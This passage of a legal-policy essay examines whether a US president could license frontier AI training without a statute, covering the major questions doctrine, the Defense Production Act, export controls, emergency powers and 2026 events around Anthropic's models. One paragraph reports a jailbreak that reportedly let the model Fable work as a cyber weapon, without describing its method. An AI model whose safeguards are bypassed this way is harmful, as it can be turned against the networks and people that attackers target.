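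The two judges also asked whether an agency with real rulemaking power could adopt the council's text as its own. They called this a good question and left it open, but noted earlier rulings that an agency cannot let a body without such power control the content of its rules. By that reasoning, CAISI could draft a safety test, and a department with a suitable statute could adopt it after its own rulemaking. The department's legal position would be weaker if it promised to enforce every future version that CAISI wrote.

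Every party asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused in *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2025). But seven of its eleven active judges joined a statement that the ruling on the council's authority had been unnecessary to the result. That gives later panels a strong reason not to treat that ruling as binding. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2024) had made a similar criticism, and saw the decision as part of a trend of courts unsettling long-standing regulatory practice.

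Donald Trump revoked Carter's order on January 20, 2025, eleven days before the court refused the rehearing. In February, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, a federal district court held that the council had lacked authority to make its 2024 revisions. An appeals court vacated that decision in July, after the council had withdrawn all its regulations.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. The council had received about 108,000 comments, and none changed its view that it could not bind other agencies without Carter's order. So the courts never settled whether the order had been enough. Rules that had lasted since 1978 ended because one president cancelled another's order, and an AI regulator whose authority rested on such an order could end the same way.

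### Major questions and emergency powers

A president would normally try to avoid these difficulties by finding an old statute that could be read to cover AI. The major questions doctrine makes that harder because it requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to set emission limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that the best system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court accepted that dictionary definitions might support this reading, but did not believe Congress had delegated such a large decision in such vague words. The Court used similar reasoning to block a vaccine rule covering 84 million people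 and the cancellation of $430 billion of student debt.

Mark and Scher are certain that a system of government approval for AI models would trigger the doctrine. They note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 and that no agency has specific authority over what AI models can do. The statute governing the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, lets it develop standards but not enforce them or punish anyone. Their conclusion seems right for a general licensing system. It is less certain for a brief security review that applied to only a handful of developers, because the review's direct cost might be much lower than that of the power-plant rule. But judges also consider political importance and novelty, and a federal permit for computation would be politically important and the first of its kind.

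Courts are unlikely to read emergency statutes more generously after the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. That act lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. Six justices held that this power did not include imposing tariffs.

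They disagreed about the reason. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues applied the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. Three others thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The passage on emergencies therefore lacked a majority, although a majority had rejected much the same argument in the 2023 student debt case. Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 act were still in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades earlier. If an emergency gave a president unlimited powers, those powers could last for decades.

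The decision does limited damage to the case for a training licence. The act allows a president to proceed by "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and the majority treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of it. The tariffs failed because a tax is a different kind of power. But the act covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest, which is a separate obstacle for a training licence.

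An order can also have large effects before a court stops it. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled, about a year after the first tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A developer might similarly have to delay a training run while waiting for a judgment it would eventually win.

### Foreign affairs, security and the silence of Congress

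Supporters of presidential power can reply that frontier AI is a matter of national security, where presidents have constitutional authority of their own. Their best precedent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Iran, Carter had agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Ronald Reagan suspended the lawsuits by executive order. An engineering company owed more than $3 million for work in Iran challenged the order and lost.

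The Supreme Court found no statute that authorised Reagan's suspension order, but upheld it because Congress had passed related laws, had long known that presidents settled citizens' claims against foreign governments, and had not objected. On this view, years of silence from Congress can amount to consent.

The argument in *Dames & Moore* does not transfer easily to AI. Presidents had been settling foreign claims since 1799, whereas federal oversight of frontier models dates from 2023 and successive presidents have reversed each other's policies. The settlement in *Dames & Moore* was also part of an agreement with a foreign state. The majority in *Learning Resources* called that decision "exceedingly narrow", and the Court had earlier declined in *Greene* to treat congressional funding as consent. Truman lost in *Youngstown* even though the country was at war and the army needed steel.

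The national security argument could still succeed in some cases. Three dissenting justices in *Learning Resources* would have exempted foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. Roberts rejected that exemption for tariffs, mainly because the Constitution gives the power to impose them to Congress alone, but he accepted that presidents have some independent powers in foreign affairs and left other cases open. A president could use this reasoning to defend controls on foreign access to a model. It would be much harder to use against a US company training a model in the United States.

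### Paying for the regulator

The Constitution bars spending Treasury money without an appropriation made by law, so a newly named lead agency starts with the staff and money it already has. For AI, that would not be much. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has had about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

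A separate AI commission created by a president would face another limit, section 1347 of title 31. A body set up by executive order can use other agencies' funds for a year, but after that it needs a specific appropriation or authorisation from Congress. Southern senators pushed the rule through in 1944, largely to stop Franklin Roosevelt from sustaining a committee he had created without Congress to fight job discrimination.

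White House lawyers have taken the limit seriously even for harmless bodies. In June 1984, Reagan's Advisory Committee on Women's Business Ownership was almost a year old. Part of its job was to "foster" private support for women entrepreneurs, which counted as operational work. *JGR/Executive Orders, 1984* (Roberts, 1984), a memo the future chief justice wrote as a White House lawyer, explains that the committee would now only "study methods of obtaining" such support, so it could continue until December as a purely advisory body. An AI commission that only gave advice could continue in the same way, but one that decided licence applications could not.

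Fees do not solve the funding problem. A general statute lets agencies charge for a service or benefit they provide, but the money normally goes to the Treasury unless Congress has let the agency keep it. The Supreme Court also limited the size of these fees in a 1974 case about the Federal Communications Commission, which was charging cable television companies 30 cents per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. The Court held that a fee must reflect the value of the service to the company that pays, because a charge to cover benefits to the general public would be a tax.

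*Learning Resources* reinforces that distinction. The government argued that a power to prohibit imports must include the milder power to tax them, but the majority disagreed. It distinguished a 1976 decision that allowed a president to charge licence fees on imported oil, because that statute used much broader language and mentioned duties nearby. A power to refuse a licence therefore does not automatically include a power to charge any fee the government chooses for one.

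### A sample order, clause by clause

A president who wanted to put all this into a single order on AI training would normally send the draft to the White House budget office and then to the Justice Department, whose lawyers check its form and legality, before signing it. They would find that only some of the clauses need Congress to act.

| Draft clause | Does it stand without a statute on AI training? |
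|---|---|
| 1. The Secretary of Commerce shall be the lead official for AI training. | Yes |
| 2. All executive agencies shall cooperate with the Secretary. | Yes, within their existing powers and budgets |
| 3. Agencies, and companies planning runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, shall report to the Secretary every three months. | Yes for agencies; no for companies |
| 4. No one shall conduct a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence from the Secretary. | No |
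| 5. Each applicant shall pay a fee of $5 million. | No |
| 6. Anyone who violates clause 4 shall pay a fine of $50 million. | No |

Clause 1 is an executive designation, which a president can make as head of the executive branch. Rasser separates the problem of creating an evaluator from the problem of creating authority to act on its findings, and clause 1 deals only with the evaluator.

Clause 2 can require the Energy Department to lend experts, or intelligence agencies to share warnings about theft. It cannot make an agency spend money on something Congress has not funded or disclose information that a statute keeps confidential. A developer cannot enforce the clause in court, because courts do not review orders that deal solely with the internal management of the executive branch. If the Energy Department sends no experts, the secretary's remedy is to raise the matter with the president.

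Clause 3 combines an instruction to agencies with an instruction to companies. The president can demand reports from agencies at will, but companies have no general duty to answer the president's questions. Like Joe Biden's reporting rule, the instruction to companies therefore needs a statute that lets the government compel information. Mark and Scher note that even with such a statute, the budget office must approve any collection that puts identical questions to ten or more persons. Without a suitable statute, the secretary could still ask developers to report voluntarily.

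Clause 4 would make a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP wait for permission to do something otherwise lawful. Black said a president could not make law of this kind by order, and defining the duty precisely with a compute threshold does not supply the missing authority. Any regulation the secretary wrote under the clause would be invalid under *Chrysler*.

Redrafting would help only a little. The president could tell the secretary to require licences "to the extent existing law permits", which would be valid but would add nothing to existing law. Or the president could instruct agencies, within the limits of procurement law, to buy AI services only from developers that submit their large training runs for approval, but a developer could refuse and give up the sales.

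Clause 5 fails along with clause 4, because the government cannot charge for a permission it has no right to require. If Congress had authorised the licence but not mentioned fees, the secretary might charge for the review under the general fee statute. If each review cost $2 million, a charge of about that size would be defensible, but the remaining $3 million of the $5 million fee would look like a tax on large training runs. The secretary could not count on keeping either part.

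Clause 6 most clearly needs Congress. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the government prosecuted shepherds for grazing sheep in a federal forest reserve without the permit that the agriculture secretary's rules required. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution because Congress had authorised the rules and had itself made breaking them a crime. The president's draft has neither form of backing from Congress. If the secretary billed a developer $50 million, the developer could refuse to pay, and government lawyers would have no statute to cite in a suit for the money.

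If a court struck down clauses 4 to 6, it could leave the others in force, because the designation and the duties on agencies can operate without them. The commerce secretary would remain the lead official and would receive whatever information about planned training runs developers chose to provide.

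## Could existing US statutes support a licence for training?

Clause 4 of the sample order fails because no statute authorises it, so a president who still wanted the licence would have to find an existing law to cite. That law would have to let the government stop a US company from training a model in the United States without permission. Suppose the company plans the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run on its own chips, with American staff and funding, and has not yet offered the model to anyone abroad. Few real developers meet all these conditions, and the government has more legal options against those that don't.

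### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to make private industry supply what the Korean War required. LawAI ranks it first among the existing powers that might help the government oversee AI. The original Act had seven titles, or parts, and included powers to requisition property and fix prices and wages. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four titles expire in 1953. The remaining three are Title I, on contracts and scarce supplies; Title III, on subsidies; and Title VII, which contains general provisions.

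Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president gather information. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may require reports from any person, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act. Congress added in 2003 that this power includes studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. BIS has mostly used the power to survey particular industries. As of LawAI's 2024 memorandum, the bureau had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

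Joe Biden's reporting requirement for developers of "dual-use foundation models" came from section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. Developers had to report on training and security, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. The 1.2 × 10²⁶ run would have required a report.

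The department began to collect these reports without publishing a rule. BIS proposed one in September 2024. It would have required companies training above the threshold, or planning to within six months, to notify the bureau every quarter and then answer its questions. BIS had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

No court ruled on whether section 705 could support Biden's reporting requirements. Critics argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. LawAI found that objection legally dubious, but thought Biden's use of section 705 was unusual because earlier surveys had covered an industry at one point in time, while he wanted reports indefinitely. It also noted that George H. W. Bush complained in 1992 that peacetime data collection under section 705 would intrude on the owners and employees of American businesses.

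Ball and Frazier (2026) took a narrower view in *Kicking the Tires*. They described Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the Act, and its information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. The statute's text seems to support LawAI's view on a one-off survey of who is training which models, since the armed forces already use frontier models. A permanent duty to hand over safety tests is harder to connect to the industrial base.

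Even on the widest reading, section 705 only lets the government require companies to answer its questions. The government could prosecute a company that hid the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run, but it could not refuse permission to one that reported the run honestly.

### Contracts, scarce supplies and voluntary agreements

Title I comes closer to control. It lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it before other work. It also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. LawAI recounts that federal agencies used the contract power during the COVID-19 pandemic to get masks and ventilators delivered on the government's timetable. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War.

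A priority contract could delay a training run. If the Pentagon ordered 100 days of work on the company's cluster, the company's own run would have to wait. But the Pentagon would have to pay, and the contract would have to be for real work that served the national defence. Based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental figures, the chip time for a run of this size would cost roughly $84 million. When the contract ended, the company could start its run without anyone's permission.

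In its most recent threat to use the Defense Production Act against an AI developer, the government demanded supply. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Act unless the company provided its technology on the Pentagon's terms. The dispute concerned Anthropic's contractual bans on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the Act's ambiguities helped both sides. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday, so no judge had to resolve those ambiguities.

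LawAI describes two ways to turn Title I into a partial licence. BIS could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or it could order companies that didn't meet them to prioritise other work. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act and thinks it unlikely.

Section 708 lets the president approve "voluntary agreements and plans of action" among companies for the national defence, and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust suits. Trump used it in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together over supply shortages, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported. LawAI suggests that AI developers could use such an agreement to pause training or set a pace for larger runs. Pachocki's proposed common limit might qualify, if a president could tie it to the national defence.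 Such an agreement would remove one obstacle, the fear of an antitrust case, but a developer that declined to sign could train as before.

### An Act with six days left

As of December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it. The Act lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived it in November until January 30, 2026, then extended it to September 30. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a short-term spending law, moved the expiration date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

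Title I would lapse at the deadline, but parts of the Act would remain in force. The expiry date does not apply to section 708, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. Under its own terms, section 705 continues for two years after the rest of the Act ends. But it authorises only inquiries that help to administer or enforce the Act, so it would authorise fewer inquiries during that time.

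A longer renewal is possible. In July 2026 the House voted 216 to 212 to pass a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. After Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

A separate bill would also extend the Act to 2031, but limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. If it passes, a president who wanted to use Title I on AI would first have to declare an emergency.

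### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains a licence requirement backed by penalties, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can quickly apply it to new technology. The Act lets the president control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items, along with some activities by US persons that support weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence.

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List of more than 3,000 items, including software and data as well as machines, that need a licence for some or all destinations. Catch-all controls cover unlisted items if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that they will go into, for example, a missile or a chemical weapon. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately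 and without public comment. It sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia on August 26, 2022, to stop unlicensed sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

BIS can also revise its general rules quickly. After BIS restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of them to stay within the limits and sold the new versions to China. BIS banned those versions a year later and skipped the usual 30-day wait before the rule took effect.

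These export controls do not cover a company that trains a model in the United States and keeps it there, because nothing crosses a border. The statute's provision on "in-country transfer" does not apply either, since the term means a change of user or use within a foreign country. The deemed-export rule applies only if a foreign national gets access.

A developer with foreign researchers is more exposed, because BIS could require a licence before they saw the training code or the weights. Losing those researchers could badly delay a run, but the company could still go ahead with staff the rule did not cover. As the June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed, a control on foreigners can also shut Americans out when a company cannot easily separate its foreign and American users. This problem does not arise during private training, when the model has no users.

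The controls on US persons give the government a better argument because they regulate conduct rather than the movement of goods. Under BIS's rules, "support" for a forbidden weapons programme includes any service that a person knows may assist it. BIS can also send "is informed" letters about such support, so it might tell a developer that a planned model would help a foreign bioweapons programme. Releasing such a model might well count as support, but it is much harder to argue that a developer is supporting the programme while the model is unfinished and nobody else can use it.

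LawAI thought that BIS could in theory use its regulations to license the creation of AI as well as its spread. It considered free speech the main legal difficulty, and noted that the regulations generally exempt software that is freely available to the public. If the training were wholly domestic, the government would have to identify an export or a prohibited kind of support before the speech question arose.

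### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president who has declared an emergency to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The emergency must concern a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. LawAI cites a count in which the Act was the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 emergencies declared since 1976.

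Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for another part of section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, on cloud computing. He relied on an emergency that Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any deal that could let one of them train a model capable of malicious cyber activity. The rule would not have required a report if an American customer had rented the same chips for the same training run.

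LawAI also sketches a partial licence, under which a US developer would have to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. This requirement might survive a legal challenge, because *Learning Resources* left intact the power to prohibit transactions. A developer that expected to earn much of its revenue overseas would have good reason to seek approval before paying for training. But it could still train the model without approval and sell only to Americans.

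To regulate the training itself, the government could point to the foreign investment in most large AI companies. The Act covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and a foreign shareholder arguably has some interest in the company's data centres. But nearly every large American company has foreign shareholders. If that were enough, the foreign-interest requirement would exclude almost nothing, and a president could use a statute about foreign threats to regulate most of the domestic economy. After *Learning Resources*, a court probably wouldn't accept that.

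The Act also exempts personal communications and "information or informational materials". Whether model weights are exempt is unsettled. If they are, the president could not use the Act even to stop a developer from sending a finished model overseas.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 has no foreign-interest requirement. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president close or take over radio stations. It also covers any "device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" within a wide range of frequencies, if the device could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Ordinary computers emit some radiation, so LawAI thinks the definition could arguably cover most of the machines that train AI. The navigation requirement weakens this reading, because a server does not guide ships or aircraft merely by emitting stray radio waves. LawAI knew of no president who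 had used the provision. The section also does not expressly provide for licensing. A president could threaten to close any data centre that trained without approval, but a court would have to accept that Congress had implicitly created a licensing system for computing in a radio law.

### Nuclear secrets, public money and consumer protection

The Atomic Energy Act bars people from disclosing "Restricted Data", which includes data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, even if they worked the data out from public sources. A permit system for access to such data already exists. LawAI suggests that the Energy Department could declare that models without certain safeguards are likely to produce Restricted Data, and require permits for them. The attorney general can ask a court to block a violation before it happens.

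That would cover at most a dangerous subset of models. Before anyone trained a model, the department would also have to judge what the model could reveal. LawAI doubts that officials could show in advance that a developer had "reason to believe" someone would use the model to harm the United States.

Federal contracts offer a broader form of control, but companies can avoid it by declining the contracts. The Procurement Act lets a president set purchasing policy by order if it has a "reasonably close nexus" to economy and efficiency in government buying. LawAI calls this a lenient standard and expects courts to uphold AI safety terms in AI-related contracts. But several federal appeals courts blocked Biden's attempt to use the same Act to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated. The power to attach conditions to grants belongs mainly to Congress.

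A self-contained company could give up its federal contracts, but it might still need suppliers that have them. LawAI proposes that the government forbid its contractors to deal with developers that ignore the safety terms. Every major cloud company and many chip suppliers sell to the government, directly or indirectly, so an unapproved developer could have trouble buying new hardware or renting extra capacity. LawAI calls this condition novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably hold up in court. That prediction looks optimistic, because the condition would use the government's purchasing to control sales between private companies. If it worked, though, it could in effect require a licence for any developer that did not already own enough chips.

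The Federal Trade Commission can sue a domestic company over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The commission has reached settlements in which companies deleted models they had built with illegally collected data. It could seek a settlement requiring a careless developer to accept outside audits before its next training run. LawAI says a series of such cases might resemble licensing, but the commission would need evidence of likely harm to consumers in each case, and a developer that had broken no rule would not need permission to train.

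### The best case for a broader reading

Title I of the Defense Production Act would probably give a government lawyer the strongest argument. It applies inside the United States, does not depend on any foreign party, and has unusually broad wording. Under the U.S. Code (2023), the president may allocate materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president thinks necessary or appropriate. Chips are materials, cloud computing is a service, and a data centre is a facility. The president could allocate large blocks of computing on the condition that nobody uses them for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without approval from BIS.

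The rest of the Act would help enforce this. Section 705 would let BIS demand training plans and inspect data centres. Section 706 lets the government ask a court to stop a violation that is about to happen, which matters much more to a developer than a $10,000 fine.

Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to ordinary buyers. In March 2020 Trump made that finding for ventilators and protective equipment in a single sentence of an executive order. A later president could do the same for AI chips. The lawyer could add that the requirement mentions only a "material", and so does not restrict control of cloud services or data centres.

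This argument stretches the meaning of "allocate". If the Pentagon needs 15,000 chips and the president reserves them for it, he is allocating them, but an order that keeps the same chips idle until their owner passes a safety test gives them to nobody and regulates the owner. The Act's history supports this objection. In 1953 Congress generally ended the use of Title I in the civilian market, except where defence needs had caused shortages, and let the power to requisition property expire. A permanent permit system for civilian computing would impose more control than Congress removed that year.

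The major questions doctrine makes this harder. The phrase "upon such conditions" is about as vague as "best system of emission reduction" in *West Virginia v. EPA*, and a court would want clearer words before reading a national licensing system into it. A short allocation order that sent chips to identified defence users during a real shortage would be much more likely to survive in court. Such an order might delay the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run by months, but it would not make the company apply for a licence.

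In May 2026 the administration was considering whether to require developers to give the government early access to finished models, a milder measure than a licence for training. Ball and Frazier concluded that existing statutes did not support even this requirement. They found that compelled disclosure of a model did not fit neatly under any part of the Defense Production Act, and that courts would probably reject attempts to stretch the emergency economic powers or the Communications Act to cover it. If the government cannot require access to a finished model, it is even less likely to have the power to forbid the model's training.

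One proposal is a voluntary test period of two or three weeks before release. CAISI would examine the model and share serious findings with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could use an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Developers would have a reason to agree because they would not want to be blamed for an attack that testing might have prevented.

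The shortlist did not include export controls, but 38 days after its publication the Commerce Department used them to impose a mandatory licence on Anthropic. That is a reason for caution about any claim that the executive has no other statutes to use. However, the export control law expressly provides for licences, and the department applied it to foreign access, which is the law's subject. No existing statute contains an equally clear prohibition for domestic training.

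| Statute | What it reaches | Does it reach domestic training by a US company? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Reports, records and inspections | Yes, but only to obtain information |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority for defence contracts; allocation of materials, services and facilities | It could delay a run; a general licence would probably fail |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Approved agreements among companies | Only for companies that agree |
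| Export Control Reform Act | Exports, foreign nationals' access, and support for certain weapons and intelligence programmes | No, unless a foreign national gets access or the work supports a forbidden programme |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Transactions with a foreign interest during a declared emergency | No, unless a court accepts a very broad idea of foreign interest |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Radio stations and some emitting devices in a war or emergency | Only on an untested and unlikely reading |
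| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons data | At most, for models likely to produce such data |
| Procurement Act and funding conditions | Contractors and grant recipients | Only for companies that take federal money or depend on suppliers that do |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Case by case, with no general duty to get permission |

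## What has the US executive done about frontier AI without a new statute?

Existing statutes give the US executive no clear power to license domestic AI training, but during 2026 the Trump administration gained considerable influence over when developers released their most capable models, and to whom. The change began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and withheld it from the public. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), a White House that had set out to free AI from government constraints was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

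### Executive Order 14409

Some officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 with AI executives present, but he cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he cancelled after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Trump said he was worried the order could be a "blocker" to the US lead over China.

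The president signed a revised version on June 2, without a ceremony. The May draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the final order cut this to 30 days. The Washington Times (2026) found only one new element, a plan to hire more cybersecurity specialists. Both versions stated that the order authorises no mandatory licence, so the lobbyists did not win that concession in May.

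Trump assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with no single lead agency. According to the Federal Register, they had 60 days, until August 1, to produce the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had only a consulting role.

The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others before deciding which models are covered. Trump gave no reason in the order for choosing the NSA, but the choice fits a threshold based on models' hacking ability. The NSA spies on foreign networks and helps defend US military networks, so it already employs people who can judge whether a model's attacks would work. They can also compare the results with secret information about foreign hackers. CAISI would struggle to do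 the same with its small staff.

A classified threshold leaves developers less certain than a compute threshold would. A company can estimate before training whether a run will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but it cannot look up how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. It has to ask the government, which may share its assessments "as appropriate". Officials also could not use this threshold to decide whether a run may start, because they need an at least partly trained model to test.

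The order binds only officials. If the NSA's director designates a model as covered, its developer has no new duty and faces no penalty for releasing it the next day. A developer that takes part can help select the trusted partners who get the model after the government. Trump set no limit on how long the public might wait for the model after that.

The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in section 3(c) lists "development", so it covers training as well as release. But it left the Commerce Department's export powers intact, and the department soon used them.

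### The letter of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of BIS's regulations lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but the firm described a requirement covering every foreign person,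 regardless of country or purpose, as unprecedented.

The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the problem. According to Sacks, a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had shown officials a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards) that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

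Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. The order carried criminal penalties, as the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) points out, so the company had little choice.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had analysed the risk itself, Kessler replied that CAISI did that kind of assessment. So BIS may have relied on the technical judgement of CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department but, unlike BIS, has no power to compel anyone.

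The Commerce Department lifted the restriction in stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, which exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. The requirement still applied to Fable 5. Four days later the department withdrew it for both models, according to Cyber Security News, though S&P Global described the reversal as partial.

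### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The letter's legality depends partly on what crosses the border when someone in Toronto uses a model in Virginia. Fable 5 is a hosted model, running on servers its developer controls. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the servers.

BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the three opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such access.

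The deemed-export rule covers a foreign user inside the United States only if the developer "releases" technology or source code to that person. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who chats with Fable never sees its weights, architecture or code. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

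Commerce could respond that access allows distillation, and Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. But distillation takes a very large number of queries, and the fact that object code can be copied has not made it a deemed export. The risk of distillation also seems a poor reason to cut off a foreign customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, based on the model's answers. BIS's regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as certain hacking tools. If Fable wrote working attack code for a foreign user, that answer might be an export even though the weights stayed in Virginia. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers or controlled items. To use this theory to justify a complete ban, the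 department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The weights themselves fit export law best. Under Joe Biden, BIS issued a rule that put some model weights on the control list, but Trump's officials abandoned it in 2025. Anthropic's foreign employees could have direct access to weights, so a letter limited to those employees would have had a much stronger legal basis. It would also have left customers unrestricted, though they were the people the government was worried about. On balance, the department had a fair case for controlling who handled the weights and a weak one for cutting off the public. One customer sued on June 23.

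BIS has a more regular option. Mayer Brown notes that once officials know which technical features concern them, the bureau could publish a temporary control that applies to every developer's models. Companies would then know the rule before they launched a product, although the control would not settle whether access is an export.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the control on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government the models' capabilities beforehand and was limiting the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

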